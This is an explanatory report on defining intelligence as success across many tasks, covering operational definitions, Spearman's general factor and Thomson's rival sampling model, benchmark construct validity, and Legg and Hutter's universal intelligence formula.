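# Intelligence defined as success at many tasks, and the objections to that definition

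## The definition and the questions it raises

Many researchers in artificial intelligence define intelligence as the ability to succeed at many different tasks. This report calls that the success definition. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) words it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, where an agent is anything that takes in information and acts. The definition doesn't mention thought, understanding or brains. Under it, we measure how intelligent something is by giving it many different tasks and counting how many it does well.

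A modern chess program beats any person at chess but can do nothing else, not even play draughts. The person it beats can do thousands of things moderately well, such as driving, cooking, filling in a tax form and comforting a friend. Most people would call the person more intelligent. The success definition is appealing because it gives a reason for this judgment, which is that the person succeeds at a much wider range of tasks, even though the program is far better at its one task.

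The definition also covers a person, a crow and a computer program, since it depends only on what each can do. Chen (2026) argues for a definition this broad in *On the universal definition of intelligence*. In Chen's view, "more intelligent" should mean the same thing when people compare two AI systems as when they compare two people, because otherwise one word would cover two concepts.

Still, the chess example supports the success definition less than it seems to, because the person could also count as more intelligent under other definitions. Someone might call the person more intelligent for understanding what a game is, or for learning chess in a few evenings, and treat the wide range of success as only a sign of that understanding or quick learning.

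### Defining a thing by how one measures it

An operational definition defines a term by the procedure used to measure it. The idea comes from the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman, who took length as his example in *The logic of modern physics* (1927). To find the length of a table, one lays a ruler along it and counts the units. Bridgman argued that these steps fully define length: "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations".

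Bridgman had practical reasons for wanting this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) traces the idea partly to his laboratory, where he produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him and all the known gauges broke down. He had to invent new ways of measuring pressure before he could know what pressure he had reached. He drew a second lesson from physics at large. Newton defined absolute time by the property of flowing evenly, without regard to anything external. But every method of measuring time compares one process with another, so none can measure that property. Physicists had also assumed that two distant events either happen at the same moment or do not, until Einstein asked what an observer does to find out and showed that the answer depends on how the observer is moving. Bridgman thought physicists would have foreseen this if they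 had paid attention to their own procedures.

Psychologists took up the idea more eagerly than physicists did, perhaps because mental states can't be measured directly. Edward Tolman, who studied problem solving in rats, defined a rat's hunger as the time since its last feeding. He needed something he could control in an experiment, though he did not deny that hunger is a feeling. Intelligence can be treated the same way, since two people who disagree about whether a machine understands algebra can still agree quickly on whether it solved an equation.

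The success definition is not yet operational, because "many" and "different" don't specify how to measure intelligence. It becomes operational once someone specifies the tasks, how each is scored, and how much each counts toward the total.

Bridgman held that two procedures define two concepts, which strictly speaking need two names. For example, a ruler gives the length of a goalpost, while the distance to the Moon comes from timing a beam of light there and back. He allowed one word for both only if the two procedures give the same number wherever both can be used. Under that rule, two sets of tests that rank the same AI systems in different orders measure different things, and at most one of them should keep the name "intelligence".

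If a procedure defines a concept, it cannot be mistaken about that concept, so a bad test of intelligence would be impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this deeper objection to the philosopher Donald Gillies. Bridgman later admitted that his claim about synonymy went too far when people took it out of context, and the behaviourist B. F. Skinner wrote in *Cumulative Record* that it "cannot be taken literally". By the 1950s, the more careful psychologists treated an operational definition as a provisional indicator of something that the measurement did not fully capture. Even on that softer view, agreement between two measures means little without an idea of what they both measure. *Operationism again*, a contribution to the psychologists' debate over Bridgman, gives the example of a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly that both read 37.

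### Performance, trait and praise

Suppose a company announces that its new model is more intelligent than the last one. The company may be reporting observed performance, meaning that the new model solved more of the problems on some list. It may be making a claim about a latent trait, an unobserved property that causes performance on many tasks. In that case, something in the new model made it solve more of those problems and should help it with problems that nobody has tried yet. Or the company may be praising the new model as better and more deserving of trust. Most such announcements are a bit of all three, but the evidence usually supports only the report of performance.

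Physical fitness is a familiar latent trait that explains why someone who runs well usually swims and climbs well too. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) also compares intelligence to physical fitness, and predicts that scores on tests of physical ability would all correlate. Positing a trait helps predict performance on new tasks. Without one, it is still possible to predict performance on a hundred-and-first task from performance on a hundred others, but only by assuming that the hundred were a fair sample of whatever comes next.

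Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, state the difference formally. Let *f*(*t*) be a model's score on task *t*, from 0 to 1, and let *Q* be a probability distribution over tasks. A purely performance-based measure is the average of *f*(*t*) over tasks drawn from *Q*. Someone who believes in a latent trait also claims that the model has some inner property *I* and that its score on each task is a function of *I*. Dhar and colleagues think AI evaluation should drop this claim. They imagine engineers building a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer trains it for average success across the three games and does well. Another posits an "athletic intelligence" behind all three and fails, because no single property can meet the games' incompatible demands.

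The story shows that an engineer can pursue breadth without believing in a trait, but it does not show that no such trait exists, because Dhar and colleagues stipulated that the three sports were incompatible. We need evidence to tell whether success at many tasks has a common cause, in people or in machines, and that evidence is easy to misread. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) examines the usual statistical method for finding latent traits, which looks for a small number of hidden factors that would account for the correlations among many scores. When Kearns applied this method to language models' test results, the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for the models' size, so a researcher who called it "intelligence" would be mislabeling the number of parameters.

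Praise is harder to separate from intelligence, because psychologists disagree about whether the definition should include it. In Legg and Hutter's collection of definitions, Cyril Burt describes intelligence as a quality that is "intellectual and not emotional or moral", and adds that testers try to discount a child's zeal and industry. But Howard Gardner counts only problems and products that some culture values, and George Stoddard lists social value among the marks of an intelligent activity. Philosophers call a concept thick when it both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" and "brave" do. If "intelligent" is thick, a researcher who redefines it as a score changes what the word describes, but the word may well still express praise.

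### Capability, generality and construct validity

The chess program and the person differ in capability and generality, which the word "intelligence" does not distinguish. Capability is how hard a task a system can do, regardless of how it does it. A program that solves olympiad geometry problems is more capable in geometry than one that can solve only school exercises. Generality is how wide a range of tasks a system can do. For example, an office assistant might be able to book a train, total a column of figures and translate a letter, but do each only at a simple level.

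Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, tried to measure capability and generality separately. They plotted an agent's success rate against task difficulty. Capability is the area under the curve. Generality depends on the curve's shape, and is highest when the agent solves every task up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it.

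They illustrate the idea with two agents that each average 0.625 over six tasks. The first scores something on every task, while the second scores zero on two, so the first looks more general. But each task consists of four items, and when all 24 are sorted by difficulty, the second looks more general. It solves the easy items reliably and drops off sharply on the hard ones. The first has scattered failures at every level of difficulty and gets every item of one kind wrong.

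Capability and generality also diverged in real results. On 25 problems that involved finding the next letter in a series, one human subject showed lower capability but higher generality than one program. On another benchmark, simple learning programs matched people in capability and surpassed them in generality. However, these findings concern steadiness within a single type of test. A chess program might score very well on such a measure if all the items were chess problems, so measuring breadth in the everyday sense requires a varied choice of items.

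The tests used to score a system also need construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. A mathematics test has little construct validity if a model can pass it by having memorised the answers. Kearns points out that users care about whether a system can do mathematics, not about the score for its own sake, and he gives several reasons why a language model's score may be a poor guide to its ability. The test questions may have been in the training data, the answer key may contain errors, and changing the names in an arithmetic problem can shift the score drastically.

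In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the articles that introduced the benchmarks, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, and only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Terms such as "reasoning" and "harmlessness" therefore raise the same problem as "intelligence", though few of them have been disputed for as long.

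### Three questions

A definition of this sort cannot simply be true or false, so Chen judges it by a standard borrowed from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap held that science often replaces a vague everyday concept with a sharper one, and that the replacement should be close enough to the old usage, exact, fruitful in producing laws and predictions, and simple. Defining intelligence as speed over 100 metres, for example, would be exact but too far from the old usage. Under this standard, the dispute over the success definition comes down to three questions.

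**Can we measure breadth of success without arbitrary choices?** Suppose the chess program scores 1 on chess and 0 on nine other tasks, while the person scores 0.5 on all ten. With equal weights, the person averages 0.5 and the program 0.1. If chess has 60% of the weight, the program averages 0.6 and the person still averages 0.5. The phrase "many different tasks" doesn't specify the weights, or even the number of tasks, since one could count openings, endgames and speed chess as three.

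Sorting tasks by difficulty does not remove the choice, because someone has to define difficulty. If a task is hard when most people fail it, multiplying two twelve-digit numbers mentally is very hard and naming the colour of a cup is very easy, so a pocket calculator succeeds at the hard task and fails the easy one. If difficulty means the number of computing steps, the order may reverse. The formula for generality is also a choice. Dhar and colleagues first define generality as average performance, then argue that an average is not enough and add a second measure, 1/*S*, where *S*² is the integral of (*h* − *m*)²*ψ*(*h*) over all difficulties *h*. Here *ψ*(*h*) is the success rate at difficulty *h*, and *m* is the average difficulty, weighted by success. They say this follows Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. However, the formula gives a generality of about 1.2 to a system that solves everything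 up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder, but only about 0.43 to a stronger system that solves everything up to difficulty 4. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues would give both systems the maximum. Sources also disagree about whether generality comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for such systems, lists one scheme with two categories, narrow and general, and a rival scheme with five levels.

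**Does the measure leave out something that belongs to intelligence?** Two systems can give the same answers in very different ways. *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior* distinguishes between how well an agent performs a task, how good its program is when one ignores the behaviour, and how well the program would do across other possible inputs. Under the success definition, the quality of the program itself counts only as evidence of further success. A critic who thinks this leaves something out has to show that the missing element matters to what people want the concept for, and an appeal to usage is not enough. Everyday speech once counted whales as fish, but in Carnap's example zoologists were right to adopt a concept that excluded them.

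**Do the word's moral associations distort its use?** Carnap's standard helps less here, because it concerns the concept, and people still hear the word's moral associations. They may take a low score as a judgment of someone's worth and a high one as a recommendation. But the success definition doesn't cover whether the goals an agent achieves are worth achieving. If readers add that judgment themselves, they may think a precise definition includes a claim that nobody has argued for.

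*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that the chip maker's chief executive made this claim in September 2026. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. The answers to these questions matter now because nobody can check a claim like Huang's without deciding how broad an AI's success must be and whether breadth is enough.

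## Intelligence as what the tests measure

"Intelligence is what the tests test," the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in a 1923 magazine article, *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*. This is an operational definition, written four years before Bridgman's book on physics. Boring was relying on a discovery made two decades earlier by Charles Spearman, who noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others that look nothing like it. Even so, psychology students often meet the definition as an example of a silly one, because it seems to define intelligence by whatever questions happen to be on the test.

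### Spearman's discovery

For *General Intelligence* (1904), Spearman tested 123 people, most of them schoolchildren. He asked the 24 oldest children at a village school in Berkshire which of two tones was higher, which of two cards was darker and which of two weights was heavier. At a preparatory school that mainly trained boys for Harrow, he measured how finely 33 boys could tell tones apart and compared the results with their examination ranks, adjusted for age.

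Spearman compared the scores by correlation, a number between −1 and 1. It is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 when they have no tendency to do so. At the preparatory school, Classics correlated at 0.83 with French and at 0.70 with mathematics, which is not very surprising for three school subjects. But Classics also correlated at 0.66 with telling tones apart, while musical talent did so at only 0.40. The figures for tones rest on only 22 boys, since he left out those who took no music lessons. Every correlation in his table was positive.

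The correlations also formed a regular order, which Spearman called a hierarchy. For example, French and mathematics both correlated more with Classics than with English, and nearly every other comparison followed the same ranking. He thought this order was far too regular to be chance. He proposed that each activity depends partly on a general ability and partly on an ability specific to it, and that Classics ranked first because it depended most on the general ability. Psychologists now call this general factor *g* and use the term "factor analysis" for the family of methods that find such factors.

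Spearman's boldest claim was that the general element in schoolwork is the same as the general element in sensing small differences. At the village school, ratings of intelligence correlated with the three sensory tests at only 0.38 on average. But measurement error lowers correlations, and the ratings correlated with each other at only 0.55 and the sensory tests at only 0.25. Spearman corrected for this by dividing 0.38 by the square root of 0.55 × 0.25, which gives roughly 1. He checked the formula on the results of a man and a woman who shot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at 0.52, and the formula gave the correct value, 1.00, for the bands they had aimed at. Still, two dozen children are a small sample for such a large conclusion, and few psychologists would now equate intelligence with fine hearing.

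Spearman was at first more careful about what the general ability was. He attributed the correlations to a common function "(or group of Functions)", left its nature out of the article, and wrote that his law needed far more evidence. According to the Science News article *Essence of g*, he later came to think that *g* tapped into a kind of mental energy.

### Three tests and one factor

Suppose a few hundred people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and jigsaw puzzles. Vocabulary correlates with arithmetic at 0.56 and with puzzles at 0.48, and arithmetic correlates with puzzles at 0.42.

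Spearman's method assumes that each person has some amount of a single unobserved factor, and that this factor is the only thing the tests have in common. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor. The correlation between any two tests must then equal the product of their loadings. We can work backwards to find them. Multiplying vocabulary's two correlations and dividing by the third gives 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, whose square root is 0.8. The same steps give 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for puzzles. These loadings reproduce the data exactly:

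- vocabulary and arithmetic: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
- vocabulary and puzzles: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- arithmetic and puzzles: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

The exact fit is no evidence for the factor, because three loadings can be tuned to match three correlations. A fourth test makes the theory easier to refute. If its loading is 0.5, it has to correlate with the others at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. The product of the two pairs' correlations also has to be the same however the four tests are split into pairs. Here 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 all equal 0.168. Spearman took approximate equalities of this kind in real data as a sign of a general factor.

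### Thomson's dice

The educational psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the sign was unreliable. He had the argument ready in 1914, but the war delayed its publication. *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor* (Thomson, 1916) used dice to make the argument.

If someone throws ten dice, then throws five of them again and leaves the rest, the totals before and after correlate at 0.5 over many repetitions, because they share half their dice. If the totals use different numbers of dice, the correlation is the number of shared dice divided by the square root of the product of the two dice counts. Two tests in Thomson's scheme used 20 and 21 dice, with five in common, so they correlated at 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.244.

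Thomson used 145 dice to stand for the abilities of one imaginary boy and made up ten tests, each scored by adding up certain dice. Of these dice, 109 counted toward only one test. The other 36 counted toward several, but none toward more than five, so there was no general factor. Even so, the expected correlations between tests differed by only 0.016 on average from a set produced by a true general factor. Thomson estimated that an experimenter would need more than a thousand subjects to tell the two apart. He and his students then threw 5,220 dice to simulate a class of 36 boys. Spearman's criterion should be about 1 when there is a general factor, and on these throws it averaged 1.04.

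Thomson had picked by hand which dice went into which tests, and Spearman objected to prearranged examples. Thomson admitted that the arrangement was not random, but replied that Spearman's criterion could not distinguish it from a general factor, which was enough for his argument. In later work, including the textbook chapter *A Sampling Theory of Ability*, he chose the overlap between tests at random.

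We can apply the random version to our three tests by supposing that the mind contains a thousand small, independent and equally important abilities. Vocabulary draws on a random 64% of them, arithmetic on 49% and puzzles on 36%. Two tests will share some abilities by chance. For instance, arithmetic should use 49% of the 640 abilities that vocabulary uses, or about 314.

| Pair of tests | Abilities used by each | Expected number shared | Expected correlation |
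|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and arithmetic | 640 and 490 | 313.6 | 313.6 / 560 = 0.56 |
| Vocabulary and puzzles | 640 and 360 | 230.4 | 230.4 / 480 = 0.48 |
| Arithmetic and puzzles | 490 and 360 | 176.4 | 176.4 / 420 = 0.42 |

These are the same three correlations, but they arise without a general ability. A fourth test that used 25% of the abilities would also give the same correlations as the fourth test above. All three original tests would, by chance, use about 113 of the same abilities, and someone might call those general. But if we added seven more tests that each used half the abilities, we would expect all ten to share fewer than one ability, and the correlations among the first three would not change.

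Shalizi (2007), in *g, a Statistical Myth*, ran a simulation of this kind. He invented 2,766 independent abilities, built 11 tests out of them, and generated scores for a thousand imaginary people. Standard software found a single factor that described 48% of the variance in the scores, and the data passed a statistical test for a single factor. In a thousand repetitions, the factor described 29% of the variance on average. Shalizi puts the typical figure for *g* on real intelligence tests at around a third.

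A factor can summarise correlations without causing them. Inferring a cause from it requires other evidence, because a single ability and many overlapping ones can produce the same correlations. Thomson concluded only that the existence of general ability was an open question.

### Is Thomson's model *g* in pieces?

Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, argues that Thomson's model is hardly a rival to general intelligence. Any of the small abilities in the model, which Thomson later called bonds, can contribute to any test, so Tredoux regards each one as a small piece of general ability and the whole pool as general intelligence. The percentages serve the same purpose as the loadings, since 64% is 0.8 squared. Thomson often said that chance alone produced the hierarchy, but he had to assume that vocabulary uses more of the mind than puzzles do, which chance doesn't explain. Tredoux also points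 out that Thomson never explained how the mind would divide a problem among hundreds of bonds and combine the answers.

Tredoux is right about the arithmetic. *Measuring mental capacity*, a comparison of the two models, also finds them statistically indistinguishable, but adds that they give radically different pictures of how the brain works. One difference is in the effect of an intervention. If *g* is a single cause, a drug that raised it should raise scores on every test that depends on it. In Thomson's model, training fifty of the thousand abilities would raise scores on each test only to the extent that the test used those fifty. Finding out which happens requires experiments rather than more correlations of the same kind.

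Shalizi (2010), in *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, suggests that the geometry of test scores might show whether one factor or thousands of separate abilities lie behind them. If one factor lies behind four tests, people's expected scores must fall along a line in the four-dimensional space of possible scores. Thousands of separate abilities impose no such limit. He offers this only as an idea for someone to pursue.

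Shalizi admits that Thomson's model produces a single factor too neatly. Real test batteries such as the Wechsler scales, a widely used IQ test, do not fit a one-factor model, because some groups of subtests correlate more than *g* alone can explain. Most researchers now arrange abilities in a hierarchy, and *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) describes a wide consensus that *g* is at the top, with broad and narrow abilities below it. A LessWrong post about Shalizi's essay reasonably objects that his case would be more compelling with a rival theory that fits the data, contains nothing like *g*, and is at least somewhat believable as an account of thinking.

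### What Boring claimed and conceded

Boring wrote during a public quarrel about testing. The American army had tested its recruits during the First World War, and newspapers reported with alarm that the average adult had a "mental age" of about fourteen. The journalist Walter Lippmann attacked the tests in *The New Republic*. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922), he argued that intelligence tests only resemble rulers in giving numbers, because people have learned to isolate length, in soldiers or in bricks, but have not isolated intelligence in the same way. In *The Reliability Of Intelligence Tests* (1922), he imagined a committee of sports experts asked to devise a one-hour test of every man's athletic capacity for his whole career, and he thought intelligence testers were claiming at least as much.

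Boring began with what anyone could observe about test scores. They differ widely between people, and trying harder doesn't change them much. A second test ranks people roughly as the first did, and scores stop improving in adolescence. From this he concluded that measurable intelligence must "at the start" mean the capacity to do well on the tests. He called this definition narrow and a "point of departure", to be used only until further observation justified a broader one. He also regretted that psychologists had not chosen a more technical word, since the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" is much broader.

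He also conceded that there is no test of pure intelligence, because every test measures some special ability too, such as skill with numbers. He therefore thought it was a mistake to treat intelligence as the whole mind. Some competent army surgeons had scored low on the tests, yet nobody questioned their value to the army. He rejected the claim that the average adult's mental growth stops at fourteen, because people keep gaining skill and knowledge throughout adult life.

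Boring compared intelligence to power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time, and a special ability to a machine that puts that power to use. This comparison gave him an answer to people who complained that the tests penalised slow, careful workers. If intelligence is power, a slow worker has less of it, even if he eventually does the same amount of work.

By that point Boring had gone beyond his definition. If intelligence is only what the tests test, a critic can't be wrong to want a test without a time limit, and Boring can't reject one by appealing to the nature of power. His argument assumed that the tests had detected a trait, which the correlations do not establish. He was more cautious about heredity. He thought a child's relative standing was largely fixed by the age of five, but left open whether inheritance or early life was responsible.

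### Going round in a circle

The usual objection to Boring's definition is that it is circular. It defines intelligence as the capacity to do well on an intelligence test but gives no way to tell which tests are intelligence tests, so a spelling test would be one if psychologists called it one.

Boring would reply that psychologists should start from the tests they already had and add others by correlation. He applied this rule strictly to animals. A rat that learns a maze shows some special ability, but Boring would not call the maze an intelligence test until someone showed that it correlated with what the other tests had in common. The rule stops people from adding tests arbitrarily, but what counts as intelligence then depends on the tests they started with.

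Shalizi thinks that this way of choosing tests makes the evidence for *g* look stronger than it is. Psychologists check a new test by correlating it with the old ones, then cite the high correlations as evidence for *g*. Any set of tests that all correlate positively must yield a general factor as a matter of algebra, so a test-maker who discards the tests that don't correlate with the rest is bound to find one. Shalizi shows this with five imaginary tests whose correlations he generated at random, so the results could reveal nothing about anyone's mind. One factor described 56% of the variance, and when he dropped the test that fitted worst, the figure rose to 68%.

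Choosing tests that correlate with one another can exaggerate the general factor, but it probably did not create the positive correlations. Examination results at Spearman's preparatory school correlated with the ability to tell tones apart, though nobody had designed the examinations to do so. Shalizi himself grants that almost any set of tests of mental abilities, skills and knowledge will show positive correlations, especially if people with special training are excluded.

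### What the scores predict

Defenders of the tests also point to how people perform at school and work. If scores predict performance on tasks that the test-makers did not choose, the tests measure more than the ability to take tests.

The evidence is strongest for school. Deary, Strand and colleagues (*Intelligence and educational achievement*, 2007) followed more than 70,000 English children and found a correlation of 0.81 between a general factor from mental tests at age 11 and a general factor from national examinations at 16. Comparing factors removes much of the error in single tests. Roth and colleagues (*Intelligence and school grades*, 2015) combined many studies and found a correlation of 0.54 with ordinary school grades, after corrections. Tests predict examination results partly because both require people to sit at a desk and answer questions.

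Schmidt and Hunter (1998) put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51, a figure that textbooks repeated for years. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, lowered it to 0.31. Sackett and another team later arrived at 0.22, using only studies from this century. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance in one measure that the other accounts for, so the estimated share fell from about 26% to about 5%.

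The dispute is mostly about how to correct for the applicants who weren't hired. Employers can rate only the people they hired, so if they hired people with high scores, the low scorers are missing and the correlation comes out too small. Statisticians can scale it up to estimate the correlation among all applicants. Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier researchers did this for far too many studies, including many that tested people already in the job, where the correction should usually be small. Their critics reply that those workers had also been selected, so leaving out the correction understates how well the tests predict performance. The right correction therefore depends largely on who applied and who was hired, which many of the old studies did not record. All of these estimates are positive, but supporters of testing can no longer treat 0.51 as settled.

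Test scores that predict other outcomes are not meaningless, but their predictive power does not show that they measure an underlying cause. Shalizi imagines a score that combines IQ, physical fitness and good looks. Each helps people succeed in life, so the combined score might predict success better than IQ alone, but it would be foolish to look for a single trait behind it.

### A score as an index

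Han van der Maas, Kees-Jan Kan and Denny Borsboom (2014) defended Boring's sentence by comparing an IQ score to the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which adds up the prices of certain shares. The average can help people follow the economy, but it doesn't cause economic growth. In the same way, a person's IQ might be a weighted sum of abilities and not their source.

They support this with a third explanation of Spearman's correlations, which they call mutualism. A child with a good memory picks up words faster, and a larger vocabulary makes new things easier to remember. Abilities that help each other grow in this way will end up correlated even if they started out independent. A general factor would then show up in the scores without a general ability causing it.

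Whether *g* is a trait or an index affects how psychologists should choose tests. If *g* is a trait, any good set of tests will measure it, much as different thermometers measure the same temperature. If it is an index, changing the tests changes what it summarizes, so no set is uniquely correct and psychologists have to choose one for some purpose, such as predicting success at school. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom allow that the number of books someone owns might belong in the index, if owning books helps the abilities reinforce each other. They also doubt that "measurement" is the right word for computing the index.

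They acknowledge that their conclusion depends on mutualism, or something like it, being true. They also think some narrower abilities may be real traits. Working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time, could depend on brain processes that researchers can identify separately. But if they are right about IQ, Boring's definition is literally correct, and the success definition requires the same choice of tasks and weights.

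### Several intelligences

Another objection is that intelligence is not one thing. In *Frames of Mind* (1983), the psychologist Howard Gardner proposed seven intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, interpersonal and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added an eighth, for recognising kinds of things in nature. Gardner drew less on test scores than on brain injuries that destroy one ability and spare others, and on people with one extraordinary talent. He argued that scores on ordinary tests correlate because the tests mostly cover language and logic.

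Visser, Ashton and Vernon (2006), in *Beyond g*, gave 200 adults two tests for each of Gardner's eight intelligences. Scores on the tests of language, logic, space, nature and understanding other people all depended heavily on a general factor, although tests of different intelligences should hardly correlate if the intelligences are independent. The tests of bodily skill depended on it much less. Gardner answered that the tests were still mostly exercises in language and logic, and did not measure the intelligences he meant. He may be right about some of them, but then his theory needs better tests before anyone can say that it fits the facts. Brain injuries don't settle whether the intelligences are independent, since someone can lose a single ability even if a general one normally contributes to it.

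Robert Sternberg divided intelligence into analytical, creative and practical parts, and later added wisdom. He argues that conventional tests mainly measure the analytical part, and in some studies his own measures improved predictions of college grades. But Brody (2003) reanalysed results from Sternberg's test and found that the three parts correlated with each other and with ordinary measures of *g*. These correlations are compatible with abilities beyond *g*, which the hierarchy already allows, but they are evidence against treating the three parts as separate intelligences.

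In 2026 the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik based a version of the objection on the conflict between exploring and exploiting. Exploring means trying things out to learn how the world works, and exploiting means using what one already knows to get a result. An agent gives up rewards while it explores and misses chances to learn while it exploits. On this view no agent can be best at both at once, so it is a mistake to rank agents on a single scale of intelligence. Gopnik has long argued that human childhood evolved to handle this conflict, with a protected period for exploring before the responsibilities of adulthood.

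Liquin and Gopnik (2022) tested this with a game in which players could lose rewards by trying things. Adults soon avoided whatever had lost them rewards, so they never found out that their idea of the rule was wrong. Young children kept exploring, so they lost more rewards than the adults but learned the true rule better. Which group counts as more intelligent therefore depends on whether the test scores rewards or knowledge of the rule.

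This is a serious problem for anyone who wants one number for all tasks. Dhar and colleagues' robot, which had to play three incompatible sports, posed a similar problem. It is less of a problem for *g*. Money spent on a house can't also go on a car, yet families with expensive houses tend to have expensive cars, because some families have more money. Similarly, exploring and exploiting could conflict within each person, and people who are good at one could still tend to be good at the other.

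### Differences between people

The house and the car also show that *g* describes differences between people. Factor analysis starts from correlations, which depend only on how people differ. If every boy in Spearman's school had got 20 more marks on every test, each would have become more able, but the correlations and the factor would have stayed the same. If all the boys had been identical, there would have been no correlations and no *g*, however clever they were.

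A person's score on *g* shows where that person stands relative to the others tested. A factor found across people also may not operate inside any one of them. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) points out that psychology has long studied individual differences and the general mechanisms of thought in separate fields, which still need joining. Researchers can compute a *g* for AI systems too, but only by testing many systems, and the result depends on which ones they include. To decide how much a single person or program can do, someone has to choose the tasks and the standard of success directly, because *g* is no help with that.

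## Legg and Hutter's formula for success across all environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) avoided picking particular tasks by including every task that a computer could simulate. Their formula gives any agent one number for how well it does across all of them.

Legg and Hutter first compared existing definitions of intelligence to find an informal one they could turn into mathematics. Their collection has 18 definitions from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional bodies, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers, one of which is their own. Three features kept recurring: intelligence belongs to an agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these features into the definition that intelligence "measures an agent's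 ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

Legg and Hutter base their argument for the formula on only ten of the definitions, which they chose because they "take, in our view, a similar perspective". The ten don't include Lewis Terman's "ability to carry on abstract thinking", which Legg and Hutter say only moves the problem to defining abstract thinking. An agent that couldn't reason, plan or learn quickly would succeed in fewer environments, so their definition covers these abilities without naming them. On this view, intelligence is the effect of such abilities. A machine might produce the same effect with abilities that people lack, which is a good reason not to list abilities in the definition. But this view assumes that the abilities matter only for the success they bring, and someone who sided with Terman could dispute that.

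The phrase "a wide range" is as vague as "many different tasks", and the formula replaces it with something exact.

### The formula

At each turn, the agent sends an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head. If the coins are biased, a good player eventually notices and changes the guess. Rewards such as treats or numbers are useful because they can guide dogs and most programs, which can't understand a task explained in words.

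The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), added up over every environment μ in E

- **π** is the agent, meaning a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is an environment, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward from everything that has happened so far.
- **E** is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
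- **V(μ, π)** is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- **K(μ)** is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **Υ(π)**, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment μ. An environment that takes one bit to describe has a weight of 1/2, one that takes two bits has 1/4, and every further bit halves the weight.

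Because they cap total reward, Legg and Hutter don't have to choose a rate for discounting later rewards. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn. Another explores for 80 turns, averaging 0.2 per turn, and then earns 1 per turn. After 100 turns the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Researchers usually settle such cases by discounting later rewards at a fixed rate, but any rate they pick is arbitrary. Legg and Hutter instead let each environment set its own balance between early and late rewards, provided the total stays within 1. How much patience counts still depends on which environments have the most weight.

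### Why simple environments count for more

A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity, because a very short program can print it. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list will reproduce them.

Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many and the weights would add up to infinity. They gave simple environments more weight because they think that intelligent agents should prefer simple explanations, a principle called Occam's razor. For example, people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, which is the correct answer on intelligence tests. But the rule 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for *k* = 1 to 4, then 58. Preferring the simple rule wouldn't help an agent if complicated rules were as common as simple ones, but the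 weights ensure that it helps on average.

Intelligence does not always lead to success. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. A player who says yes wins the note. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player says yes, not knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in that round. A less intelligent player who has missed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means choosing the actions most likely to succeed given what one knows. Their formula therefore measures expected success over many environments, and a lucky result in one of them counts for little.

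The weights depend on how complex an environment is, which is different from how hard it is to do well there. A very complex environment could still give the full reward whatever the agent does. Because the weights use complexity, Legg and Hutter don't have to define difficulty.

Legg and Hutter then estimated how a few agents would rank. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude learner would score higher if it kept a table of which actions had earned rewards after which observations, used the table to pick the most promising action 90% of the time, and acted randomly otherwise. This ranking fits the ordinary judgment that a chess program is narrow.

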